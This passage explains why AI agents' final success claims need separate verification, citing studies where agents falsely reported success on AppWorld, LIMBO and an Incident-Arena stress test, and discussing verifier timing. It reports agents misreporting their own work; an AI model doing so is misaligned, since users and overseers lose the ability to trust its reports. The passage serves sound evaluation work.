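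Final claims need a separate check because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that on AppWorld, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Agents still made false claims when told to verify their changes. In LIMBO, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the 1,279 runs in which they had caused a duplicate.

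A claim can also be true when the agent checks it and false moments later. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), an outside process broke a database again about once per second after every repair. Agents reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs, each time after a test write succeeded while the database was briefly working. The record should therefore include the time of each check.

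The verifier must also check at the right time. If it inspects the payment service as soon as the agent stops, it can miss a charge that arrives a minute later. LIMBO avoids this by waiting for all outstanding requests to finish before it grades the run.
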